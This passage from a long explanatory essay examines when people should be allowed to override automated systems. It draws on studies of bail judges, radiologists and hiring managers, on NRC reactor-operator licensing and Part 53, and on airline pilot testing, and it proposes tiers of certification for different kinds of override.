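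The type of participant made no significant difference in the review, although participants ranged from doctors to students and online crowdworkers. This is weak evidence that expertise doesn't help, because the studies also differed in their tasks and software. But it does count against the assumption that putting a professional in charge is enough. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference either.

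### Judges and hiring managers

Override skill is much harder to measure in real jobs than in experiments. Researchers can plant errors in an experiment and score every answer, but in a real job the outcome of the alternative decision is usually unknown. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to measure override skill among bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States.

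The judges decided whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges handled 37,855 cases and overrode the recommendation in 18 per cent of them. They overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain.

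A lenient judge will release more people who go on to offend, but this may reflect a greater tolerance for risk rather than poor judgement. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked how the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores would have behaved.

Some of those low-scoring defendants had stayed in jail, so nobody knew what they would have done outside. But the court's rota assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The most lenient judges released nearly everyone with a low score, and how those defendants behaved shows roughly how the ones detained by strict judges would have behaved. The researchers could estimate the missing outcomes by extending the trend across all 62 judges to a release rate of 100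 per cent.

They estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. About 69 per cent did worse than if they had drawn lots to decide whom to release. Overall, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9 per cent missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent if everybody had been released.

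The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm, and their advantage lasted. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. After allowing for statistical noise, they found a correlation of 0.64 between performance in the two halves, which luck would not produce.

Years of experience, a law degree and a past career as a prosecutor had no significant relationship with judges' performance, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. However, judges were placed in that group unless there was at least a 90 per cent probability that they did worse than the algorithm, so it includes some who probably did worse. With 62 judges, a modest benefit of experience could also have gone undetected.

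In the bail court, good and bad judges made overrides about equally often, but in hiring, frequent overriding was a bad sign. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2017) studied 15 firms that had introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whomever they preferred. After the test was introduced, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people.

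The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant while a higher-rated one in the same month's pool went unhired. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. A one-standard-deviation increase in a manager's exception rate was associated with 6 to 7 per cent shorter job tenures. The median worker in these jobs stayed 99 days, and the firms paid for weeks of initial training, so early departures were expensive.

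This was not an experiment, and the records show hires but not job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues checked this by looking only at pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, and the result held. They also looked at applicants whom a manager first passed over and hired in a later month. Among these, greens stayed about 14 per cent longer than the reds hired ahead of them, but only 4 per cent longer than the yellows, a difference too small to be sure of. At the firms that recorded output per hour, the exceptions did not bring in faster workers either.

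Assessors have to consider override frequency alongside outcomes, and even then it may reflect pressure instead of skill. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. A lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, who can presumably point to the recommendation if the defendant reoffends. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote and went back to normal soon after it, with little change in defendants' misconduct. The judges' skill had not changed in those few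 months, so an assessor who looked only at their pre-election records would have misjudged how they normally behave.

### Information the system lacks

The usual argument for human override is that people can have information the system lacks, which economists call private information. Adam Hart noticed a dialysis catheter below his patient's collarbone, which is an example if the sepsis software had no record of it.

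People often have useful information that the AI lacks. In the chest X-ray experiment, the AI had only the image, and radiologists who also saw the patient's clinical history came 4 per cent closer to the specialists' verdict. A persistent cough makes it more likely that a cloudy patch is pus from pneumonia, and the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that an ideal combination of the radiologists' readings and the AI's predictions would score 0.88 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1. The AI alone scored 0.85. The radiologists lost this possible gain when they combined the AI's predictions with their own judgement.

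The bail study comes closest to explaining why some people override better than others. Angelova and colleagues built a second model that predicted each judge's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm, such as age and previous arrests. The models of good and bad judges performed almost equally well, which suggests that good judges were not much better at weighing those facts. But good judges made better decisions than the models of themselves, while bad judges made worse ones. The difference therefore seems to lie in how judges used information the algorithm didn't have.

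In a survey about setting money bail, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, while the worse judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Court records showed that the worse judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in results.

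Having extra information therefore doesn't prove that someone can override well. All 62 judges had it, and most made worse decisions by using it. Hiring managers had interviews and CVs as well as the test results. If they had overruled the test only when an interview or CV revealed something important, the managers who made the most exceptions should have made the best hires.

A person can also lose the advantage when the algorithm improves, even if their own skill stays the same. These judges generally decided before the hearing, using a printed report that listed the charges, the defendant's address, any comments from the pretrial officer and the risk scores. Much of the information that the good judges had and the algorithm lacked was in that report, and a newer system could use all of it. When Angelova and colleagues compared the judges with a more sophisticated algorithm that used no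 additional facts, the estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90 to 95 per cent. A certificate for overriding the old algorithm would be weak evidence that its holder should be allowed to override the replacement.

The reverse can also happen. A radiologist certified on cases with full clinical histories might later work for a remote reading service that sends only images. The certificate would still be formally valid, but part of its justification would be gone because the radiologist could no longer see the histories.

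### From the average to the individual

Angelova and colleagues found that 90 per cent of judges do worse than the algorithm. On the study's figures, taking the override away from all judges would reduce misconduct on average. It would also prevent the few who improve on the algorithm from overriding it, and those judges tended to make racially fairer decisions as well as more accurate ones. The researchers conclude that no single policy on human oversight will suit everyone, because a policy's effect depends on the ability of the person who can override.

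That is the best argument for individual certification, but the same study shows how hard it would be. Although the judges had an average of about 610 cases each, the researchers warn that most of their estimates for single judges are too imprecise to show reliably how well that judge performed. They can estimate roughly what share of the group is good, but the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so the true share could be close to zero or a little over 20 per cent.

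Ana's ratio of 30 is comfortably above the 19 she needs at a 5 per cent error rate. But if an assessor had only her 1,000 cases to go on, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that ratio would run from about 18 to 49. The assessor could not quite rule out that she falls short, even with a record that long and the right answer known in every case.

Planting known errors in a test makes up for the shortage of real mistakes, but the test may still certify mostly bad overriders because good ones are rare. If 10 out of 100 judges beat the algorithm, a fairly good test might pass 80 per cent of those 10 and wrongly pass 20 per cent of the other 90. It would certify 8 good judges and 18 bad ones, so fewer than a third of certificate holders would be good, and it would turn away 2 good judges. For most holders to be good, the test would have to wrongly pass less than about 9 per cent of the others.

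An employer might tolerate 18 bad holders out of 26 if the certificate allowed only stops that are easy to undo. For substitutions, it would be safer to withhold the power until there is strong evidence that a person should have it. A refusal on those terms means the employer cannot yet tell whether the person is competent. An honest employer would explain this and let the person build up a record, perhaps by writing down what they would have done while the system's decision stands.

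The finding that human-AI combinations work best when people outperform the AI carries the same risk, because Vaccaro and colleagues compared the averages of whole experiments. Some participants may have been excellent even in an experiment where people as a group did worse than the AI, and they cannot be identified from the pooled figures.

### Whether training helps

None of the studies above shows that training people to override makes them better at it, because none compared people who had such training with people who hadn't. Training would be an obvious response if good overriders are rare.

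The chest X-ray experiment comes closest. Before it began, every radiologist received an explanation of how the AI worked and how accurate it was, saw its output for 50 example patients and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. They still did poorly at combining its predictions with their own judgment. They might have done worse without the preparation, but there was no unprepared group to compare them with. Agarwal and colleagues also offered some participants a bonus for accuracy, but it had no significant effect, so the problem was evidently not a lack of effort.

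Other researchers have proposed what to teach. Angelova and colleagues suggest telling judges which extra facts deserve attention, such as a defendant's finances when setting money bail. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggests that users should learn how a system reasons and feel accountable for their own decisions. These ideas are reasonable but still need testing. Accountability in particular may not improve decisions, since public pressure before elections changed what judges did without making them more accurate.

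A convincing trial would randomly assign overseers to training or no training, then measure both their rates on fresh cases, including some where the system wrongly gives no alert. Random assignment matters because a low score is partly bad luck. If a hospital sent its ten worst scorers on a course and tested them again, their average would probably rise even if the course taught them nothing. The trial should also test people again some months later, and with a different system, to find out whether they learned to oversee AI or only to recognise one product's usual errors.

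Another way to use human skill is to decide in advance who handles which cases. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best division of cases for their radiologists, given the mistakes the radiologists made. It sends most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who never sees the AI's prediction, and few to a radiologist who does. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with the AI's prediction. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the review by Vaccaro and colleagues divided the work beforehand in a roughly similar way. In those three, the human-AI combination beat the better of person and AI alone by an average of 0.22 standard deviations, but with so few results the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87.

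## Matching kinds of override to levels of competence

Once an employer has decided who handles which cases, it must also decide what each person may do when the system looks wrong. Under the break-even rule, the first question about any override power is how much harm a mistaken use does. This depends partly on whether anyone can undo the mistake. A warehouse clerk who wrongly cancels an automatic reorder can place it again the next morning, with a day's delay. If the clerk wrongly overrides the cold-store thermostat, the fish will have spoiled by morning.

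The skill needed for an override also depends on how much time there is to decide. With a day, a junior can ask a senior, so a workplace needs only one highly skilled person within reach. If there are only ten seconds, whoever is there decides alone and needs more skill to substitute a decision or take over the controls. But reserving the stop button for qualified people may mean that nobody presses it when there is no time to fetch one of them.

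### Who may touch a reactor's controls

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has turned these considerations into unusually detailed rules. *Conditions of licenses*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows only a licensed operator or senior operator to manipulate a plant's controls. *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, in the code's online edition (eCFR), defines "controls" as only the equipment that directly affects the reactor's power level or its reactivity, which is roughly how fast the chain reaction is growing or dying away. Other staff may operate equipment that affects the reactor indirectly, but only with the knowledge and consent of the licensed operator at the controls.

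The eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* sets out how people qualify for a licence to operate a reactor. Applicants take a written examination that samples 14 topics, from reactor theory to emergency procedures. They also take an operating test, normally on a simulator and in a walk-through of the plant. The test includes reading alarms and controlling the reactor in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions. Before applying, they must have made at least five significant changes to reactivity or power, on the plant or its simulator. Trainees may handle the controls only under the direction and in the presence of a licensed operator.

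Senior operators may also direct other operators, which calls for additional judgement. Their written examination tests this judgement by drawing on seven further topics, including the plant's operating limits and the reasons for them, and how to judge the state of the plant and choose the right procedure.

Even the switch that shuts down the reactor counts as a control, so a cleaner who smells burning may not use it. This restriction has little downside, because the rules require a licensed operator at the controls whenever the plant is running, so the cleaner always has someone to tell. Automatic systems can also shut down the reactor if nobody acts. Recovering from an unplanned shutdown requires a senior operator on site.

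Licensed operators can still override an automatic system wrongly. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically to replace cooling water that was escaping through a stuck valve. A misleading water-level reading convinced the operators that the system held too much water. They cut the flow from the pumps, and part of the core melted.

### Departing from the licence in an emergency

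Nuclear plant staff work within written limits as well as automatic ones, and occasionally following a limit would make the plant less safe. Suppose a limit on how fast operators may cool the reactor protects its steel vessel, but faster cooling seems to be the only way to control a leak. The NRC's rules, in 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y), let the plant break the limit. Airline captains have a comparable emergency power.

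The plant may depart from its licence only in an emergency, and only if the action is reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety. It may not do so if an action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection is "immediately apparent". At minimum, a licensed senior operator must approve the departure before anyone carries it out.

The words "immediately apparent" make the test depend on what staff can see at the time. Staff do not have to prove that no lawful alternative exists, and finding one a month later does not prove that they broke the rule. But staff who know the limits poorly will overlook lawful alternatives that a better-prepared colleague would see at once. This is a strong reason to have the departure approved by someone whose examination covered the limits and their purposes.

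Some of these limits apply to people, not machines, so departing from a limit does not always mean overriding an automated system. Such a departure is still the closest working model for a safeguard bypass, because it suspends a protection designed in calmer conditions.

When there is no emergency, the decision can be left to the regulator. Following a limit strictly may sometimes force a shutdown that does not benefit health or safety. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes how the regulator can then choose not to enforce the limit. The senior operator's power is for occasions when waiting for the regulator's decision would be dangerous.

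The phrase "as a minimum" later caused confusion. In 2004 the NRC approved an industry template for security plans under which even a plant's highest-ranking official needed a licensed senior operator's approval to depart from the licence. Some in the industry asked whether this contradicted the NRC's earlier position. The NRC's draft answer, *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), explained that a senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may approve a departure. If more senior staff are available, the decision passes to them. They don't need a senior operator's licence or the agreement of someone who has one, although a plant may choose to require both approvals. The NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summaries* (2008) lists the final version as issued that October.

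This arrangement puts rank above tested skill when a mistake could be very serious. It has some merit, since a director may know more than the control room about evacuation, security or outside help. An unlicensed director also cannot operate the controls, so a licensed person will often be involved anyway. But that person may carry out the decision without agreeing that it is wise. A scheme that ties authority to skill would do better to follow the stricter template, under which the director could make the decision and a senior operator would confirm that no action within the limits would be good enough. With a senior operator already in the control room, this should take little time.

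### Plants that do not rely on their operators

In March 2026 the NRC published Part 53, new rules for licensing reactors. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path* describes the rules as optional and effective from 29 April. Part 53 creates a class of "self-reliant-mitigation" plants, which must be able to cope with accidents without their operators' help. These plants use "generally licensed" operators, who do not apply to the NRC for individual licences.

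The eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* lists five design criteria. They refer to "credited" human actions, meaning actions the plant's safety analysis relies on someone taking.

- The plant meets its safety performance criteria without relying on human action to limit the effects of an accident.
- Its risk assessment shows that it can also handle each of the events analysed without human action.
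- A study of which tasks fall to people and which to equipment finds no safety function that relies on a credited human action.
- The plant responds to those events using only protections that credible human error cannot disable, whether somebody does the wrong thing or fails to do the right one. Equipment failures must not create a credible need for anyone to operate the plant by hand.
- The plant has adequate defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection in case one fails, without needing any important human action.

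The NRC explained how strictly it reads these criteria in response to public comments. One commenter wanted software controls to count as protection against human error. NRC (2026) refused because it wanted highly robust mechanisms, such as inherent features of the design or purpose-built engineered protections. For example, in some reactors the chain reaction slows as the fuel heats up, an inherent effect that no operator can switch off by mistake. Another commenter objected that the draft seemed to require every layer of protection to work without people. The NRC changed the wording because it did not want to discourage plants from letting operators add a layer.

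Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators*, operators at these plants must still be able to judge whether equipment is fit for service, manage maintenance, keep radioactive releases within limits and interpret plant data in an emergency. They also direct other staff and notify the authorities. They must be able to start a reactor shutdown from any location where that is necessary, even though the safety analysis does not depend on their doing so.

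Generally licensed operators keep some powers that belong to senior operators elsewhere. The NRC treats the two roles as equivalent because both can direct other operators. Under the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, a generally licensed operator can approve an emergency departure from the plant's licence.

The main difference is how the NRC checks their competence. It issues the general licence by rule to anyone who holds a suitable job at the plant and follows the conditions in the eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators*. The plant must bar anyone who has not met its training and testing requirements from such a job, and the eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* explains what those requirements must cover.

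| | Individual licence at existing plants | General licence under Part 53 |
|---|---|---|
| How a person gets it | Applies to the NRC, which decides each case | Qualifies through the plant's programme and takes up the job |
| Examination | The NRC prepares or approves each examination | The NRC approves the examination programme |
| Health | Medical examination every two years | No comparable medical examination, but drug and alcohol rules apply |
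| Recent practice | At least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter | The plant sets its own proficiency programme |
| Further testing | Written examination within a programme lasting up to two years, and an operating test every year | At intervals that the plant proposes and the NRC approves |
| Duration | Six years, renewable, or until the person leaves | Until the person leaves the job |

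The eCFR's *Cessation of individual applicability* ends a person's general licence when they leave a job that may involve the controls. The NRC can suspend an individual's licence sooner. The plant must send the NRC a list of licence holders every year.

Commenters objected to the compromise for opposite reasons. One argued that simulator requirements were excessive for people with no safety functions to perform. The NRC replied that it had to approve the training programme to keep licensing conditions uniform, and needed periodic examinations to confirm that operators kept their knowledge. Another commenter wanted generally licensed operators to have the same kind of licence and medical standards as other operators. The NRC answered that generally licensed operators' "minimal safety impact" justified less oversight. This reasoning depends on the operators' effect on safety, not on how automated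 the plant is, so a highly automated plant that needed a person to step in to keep it safe once in ten years would still need individually licensed operators.

This applies the break-even rule to design, since engineers who limit the damage a wrong override can do also lower the skill it requires. But the NRC also requires the plant to be safe when its operators fail to act. Even if pressing a button by mistake does no harm, operators still need skill if the reactor will melt down unless somebody notices the problem and presses it. Testing can become much less demanding only when neither a mistaken override nor a missed one can do much damage.

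The weak point is that analysts must decide which human errors are credible. They may fail to imagine one, and the people they have excused from stricter testing may then make it. Changes to the plant could also make it rely on operators again, so Part 53 requires the owner to ensure that the design continues to meet all five criteria. The rule is too new for any plant to have built up an operating record under it.

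The NRC's proposed rules for very small reactors (Federal Register, 2026) extend the idea, again separating generally licensed operators from those at "operator-dependent facilities". According to an NRC summary, plants could also propose their own fitness-for-duty programmes where operator action is not critical to safety.

### Letting anyone stop the work

Many other workplaces let people stop a job without passing a test. This permission, known as stop-work authority, covers everyone on an American offshore platform. On construction sites, a crane operator must obey a stop signal "irrespective of who gives it", according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2012). A passer-by may have seen something the operator cannot see from the cab. Restarting takes more competence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Authority to stop operation*, an operator with a safety concern can refuse to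 handle loads until a qualified person has determined that doing so is safe.

Toyota's assembly workers can pull a cord or press a button when they find a problem. This calls a team leader, but the line normally keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work station. If the leader solves the problem by then, a second pull cancels the stop, and if not, the line halts.

An assembly line stops if nobody responds when a worker pulls the cord, whereas a refinery keeps running if nobody acts on an unqualified worker's recommendation to shut down. If halting is safe, a workplace can therefore have an expert review each stop and still protect the person who raises the alarm.

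People who have the right to stop do not always use it. BBC News reported in 2007 that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while workers at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled a similar cord about twice a week. BBC News attributed the difference to a long history of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. The plants differed in size and in what counted as a reason to pull, but those differences are unlikely to explain a thousandfold gap.

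Chevron's Richmond refinery had a stop-work policy before the 2012 fire. The US Chemical Safety Board found that some of the people dealing with the leak had doubts about keeping the unit running, but it kept running until the pipe ruptured. Like the riders who walked past the stop button at Davis station, they had permission to intervene and did not use it. But shutting down a refinery takes longer and costs more than stopping an escalator, and it is harder for one worried person to insist on it.

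None of these cases is a controlled comparison, but together they suggest that what happens after a stop matters more than a certificate. When a worker at Toyota pulls the cord, someone comes over to help, so workers have a reason to pull it again. Managers can monitor this by counting stops. If a workplace goes a year without one, either nothing has gone wrong or people are afraid to speak up, and a drill with a planted fault would help show which.

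Letting everybody press the button does not ensure that anybody is watching for danger, a gap that certification can fill. If an employer assigns someone to watch a system and stop it when necessary, that person should have to show an adequate hit rate, even though everyone else may press the same button untested. Passers-by provide useful extra protection, but the safety plan cannot depend on them.

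### Why a stop needs a safe state

Letting anyone stop a system makes sense only if stopping leaves it safe. An escalator meets this condition because people can still walk on it after it stops. A nuclear reactor still needs cooling after shutdown, because radioactive decay in its fuel keeps producing heat. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three of them melted down.

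After a serious accident, the NRC's insurance rules require plant owners to spend the insurance money first on making the reactor "safe and stable". Shutting it down is only one of five kinds of action the rules list for this purpose. The others are long-term cooling, preventing the chain reaction from restarting, controlling radioactive releases and securing equipment to limit people's exposure to radiation.

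A safe state must therefore be one that the system can reach from whatever it was doing and maintain without skilled help until a qualified person arrives. A crane that stops with a load in the air meets this condition if its brakes hold and people can move out from underneath, but not if the wind is rising and the load has begun to swing. The state must also be safe for others who depend on the system. Stopping a faulty water pump may protect the pump but leave a hospital without water.

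When a system has no safe state to stop in, as with an aircraft in flight, the person who presses "stop" has in effect begun a takeover, because someone must immediately do something difficult to keep things safe. The best remedy is to build a safe state, for example by adding cooling that works without power or operators. Failing that, the untrained person's button should summon someone who can bring the system to rest and is close enough to respond in time. Locking the button away removes the risk of a bad stop, but it also prevents the person who has noticed the danger from using it to raise the alarm.

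### Proposed tiers for the five kinds of override

Five tiers of certification can match the five kinds of override. Tier 0 requires no test. Tier 1 requires people to show that they can tell the system's right outputs from its wrong ones, with an acceptable hit rate and false override rate. Tier 2 adds the ability to choose a better decision, and tier 3 the ability to operate the controls by hand in realistic emergencies. Tier 4 adds knowledge of what each safety limit protects against and how to manage without it. Each tier includes the ones below it, much as the senior operator's examination includes the operator's topics. A workplace needs only the tiers that match the powers it grants, and the pass marks should come from the break-even rule for its own system.

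Rejection is the hardest kind of override to match to a level of competence, because its danger depends on what happens if the job stays undone. Part 53 lets a reactor adjust its output to the demands of the electricity grid if an operator or an automatic system can immediately refuse any demand that might endanger the plant. An automatic system is enough because refusing leaves the reactor's output as it was. When Adam Hart refused to give the fluids, however, his patient still needed treatment, and a physician had to choose it.

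| Override | Proposed tier | Reasons | When to change the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0: anyone present | A needless stop usually does little harm, a qualified person can restart the system, and there may be no time to find one first | Raise to 3 if there is no safe state. An assigned overseer needs at least tier 1 in any case |
| Rejection | 1: can judge the system's outputs | It affects one output, and there is often time to look again, but needless rejections add up | Lower to 0 if leaving the job undone is harmless. Raise to 2 if someone must quickly find an alternative |
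| Substitution | 2: can also make the decision | The person must notice the error and choose the right replacement, and a bad replacement can do as much harm as a bad output | Lower to 1 if a tier 2 colleague must approve the replacement before it takes effect |
| Takeover | 3: can also operate the controls | Mistakes take effect at once, may be impossible to undo and leave little time to ask for help | Lower if the design limits the damage from both wrong actions and failures to act |
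| Safeguard bypass | 4: also understands the safety limits, and gets a second qualified person's approval where time allows | It removes a protection against later mistakes, including those of the person who bypassed it | Refer the decision to an outside authority if there is time |

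## Testing the skill to take manual control: airline pilots

Airlines have tested pilots for decades on the skill tier 3 requires, which is flying by hand in realistic emergencies. The autopilot flies most of a typical trip, but when it disconnects, a pilot has to take over.

Pilots in the United States gain their permissions in steps. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues private, commercial and airline transport pilot certificates, each requiring more flying experience than the last. These cover broad groups of aircraft, such as aeroplanes with more than one engine. A *type rating* adds permission to command one type, such as the Boeing 767. The eCFR's *§ 61.31 Type rating requirements, additional training, and authorization requirements* requires captains to hold one for jets, nearly all large aircraft and any other type the FAA singles out. First officers at American airlines,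 who are second in command, also need one.

For smaller differences, training and an instructor's signature are enough. Pilots need these to fly with night-vision goggles, for example, or to command a pressurised aircraft that can fly above 25,000 feet. They also need them for each model with "simplified flight controls", so the FAA treats even easier controls as requiring specific skill.

A type rating licenses someone to fly the aircraft, and overriding its automation is only one part of flying it. An examiner who passes a pilot has judged that the pilot can take off, navigate, handle emergencies and land, but has not separately judged whether the pilot can tell when the automation is wrong.

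### What the test contains

The practical test has an oral part and a flying part. The eCFR's *§ 61.157 Flight proficiency* divides the test into eight areas for aeroplanes, including take-offs and landings, emergency operations and stall prevention. A stall occurs when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The FAA's *Airline Transport Pilot and Type Rating for Airplane Airman Certification Standards* (2019) gives a standard for each manoeuvre. In a steep turn, the pilot must bank at least 45 degrees by instruments alone and stay within 100 feet of the starting height and 10 knots of the starting speed.

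The eCFR's *§ 61.64 Use of a flight simulator and flight training device* lets experienced pilots take the whole flying part of the test in a simulator of one of the two highest grades. A jet applicant counts as experienced with, for example, an unrestricted rating on a similar jet, or 2,000 flying hours, including 500 in similar turbine-powered aeroplanes. Others must perform five tasks in the real aircraft, including a take-off and a landing, or accept a restricted rating. Pilots with a restricted rating cannot captain that type until they have spent 25 hours doing the captain's job in flight while a fully rated captain watches. Other schemes could copy this halfway stage for people who have passed a simulated test but have little real experience.

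Simulators also allow harsher tests. In a real aircraft, an examiner tests the response to an engine fire by having the pilot throttle back and pretend to shut down the engine and discharge the extinguisher. In a simulator, the pilot has to carry out every step.

### How much of the test concerns failing automation

None of the standard's 48 tasks is devoted to automation failure. Five of the seven emergency tasks are about engine failures. The edition now in force, reprinted as the FAA's *Airline Transport Pilot and Type Rating Airplane Airman Certification Standards* (2024), has the same task list.

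Automation comes up within other tasks. Applicants must know what happens when the autopilot or automatic throttle disconnects unexpectedly. They must fly at least two approaches to the runway without the autopilot, and should fly some with backup instruments. They also bring the aircraft close to a stall three times. One of these should result from commands to the autopilot, so that the pilot has to recover from a situation the autopilot has flown into. The current edition lists detecting system failures and monitoring automated systems among the risks that applicants must manage. An examiner can choose to add an automation failure to the emergencies.

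These items test how well pilots fly by hand more thoroughly than they test whether pilots know when to take over. The pilot sets up the near-stall on the examiner's instructions, so they know it is coming. A pilot who flies an approach without the autopilot on request demonstrates control of the aircraft but has not had to notice anything wrong. The test does not measure a false override rate either, since nobody counts how often a pilot disconnects an autopilot that was flying correctly. It therefore examines the skill that tier 3 adds, and largely assumes the tier 1 skill of telling right outputs from wrong ones.

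### The captain's emergency authority

Both pilots on an airliner may hold the same type rating, but only one, normally the captain, is pilot in command. The eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes this person the "final authority" on the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot in command may break the flight rules to the extent needed to deal with it. A captain who uses this power to depart from an air traffic control clearance must tell the controllers as soon as possible and obtain a new clearance, according to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015).

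At a nuclear plant, a senior operator must approve an emergency departure from the licence before anyone carries it out. An airline captain can decide and act alone, which suits emergencies that may last less than a minute. This authority only lets the captain depart from rules, and does not change what the aircraft will physically allow.

### Limits that a type rating does not remove

On 1 July 2002 a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo jet were on course to collide over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried collision-avoidance equipment, which coordinates between aircraft to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller who had noticed the danger late told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the equipment told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the cargo jet's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the cargo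 jet's crew followed the equipment, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The Tupolev's pilots had the skill to fly either manoeuvre, but they had conflicting guidance about which instruction came first. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, made it explicit that pilots must follow the collision-avoidance command even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A better test of individual judgement would not justify relaxing this rule. The system works because the two crews fly opposite manoeuvres, and a pilot who makes a reasonable choice independently can fly into the path of one who obeys.

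Other limits are built into the aircraft. *Flight-envelope protection* uses computers to keep an aircraft within safe angles, speeds and loads. On modern Airbus airliners in normal operation, a pilot who pulls the control stick all the way back gets nearly all the lift the wing can provide without stalling it. Pushing the stick fully sideways cannot bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees. On Boeing's computer-controlled airliners, such as the 777, the controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past it.

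Supporters of Boeing's approach point to a China Airlines 747 that fell into a dive over the Pacific in 1985. The crew recovered by pulling about 5 g, or five times the force of gravity, which damaged the aircraft but saved it. Airbus computers would have limited them to 2.5 g. Supporters of Airbus reply that its protections would have made such a dive less likely, and that they let a frightened pilot pull as hard as possible without judging how much is too much. In break-even terms, Airbus assumes that pilots who demand more than the limit are usually wrong.

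Automatic flight protection can act wrongly when sensors fail. In 2014, frozen sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 led its computers to treat normal flight as the approach to a stall and push the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The crew regained level flight but had to keep holding the stick back until they switched off a unit that supplied data to the protection system. European regulators then gave pilots of similar aircraft an emergency procedure for doing this. The procedure is a clear example of a safeguard bypass, and pilots need to know which unit to switch off.

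The same pull on the controls can therefore have different results in an Airbus and a Boeing, which is a good reason to rate pilots separately for each aircraft type. Regulators still have to decide how much two versions of an aircraft must differ before pilots need separate training, a question the Boeing 737 MAX made notorious.

### Air France flight 447

Envelope protection also depends on valid sensor readings, and a crew can lose it when they most need it. On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the computers switched to a mode without stall protection.

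The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. The one flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet while losing speed. A stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute, but the pilot kept pulling. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute of the autopilot disconnecting, too late to prevent the stall. The captain returned soon afterwards and could not work out what was happening. By then the warning had stopped, because the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected the readings. Lowering the nose was the right response, but when the pilot did so, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, and everyone on board died.

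The aircraft would have kept flying if the crew had held the nose and the thrust roughly where they had been while dealing with the fault. France's accident investigators, the BEA, found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there. Controls respond differently in thin air, and cruising speed is closer to stall speed. Both co-pilots' ratings covered the aircraft at every altitude, including conditions they had not been trained for. American rules had a similar gap, because the flight training that § 61.31 lists for high-altitude aircraft includes normal cruising, loss of cabin pressure and emergency descents, but not flying by hand after the autopilot disconnects.

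The BEA recommended that pilots regularly practise hand-flying and stall recovery at high altitude, and European airlines have had to train pilots to prevent and recover from upsets such as stalls since 2016. In the United States, the main impetus was another 2009 crash, in which a commuter aircraft stalled near Buffalo, New York. Congress ordered new stall training, and since 2019 airline pilots have had to practise recovering from a full stall and hand-flying with unreliable airspeed.

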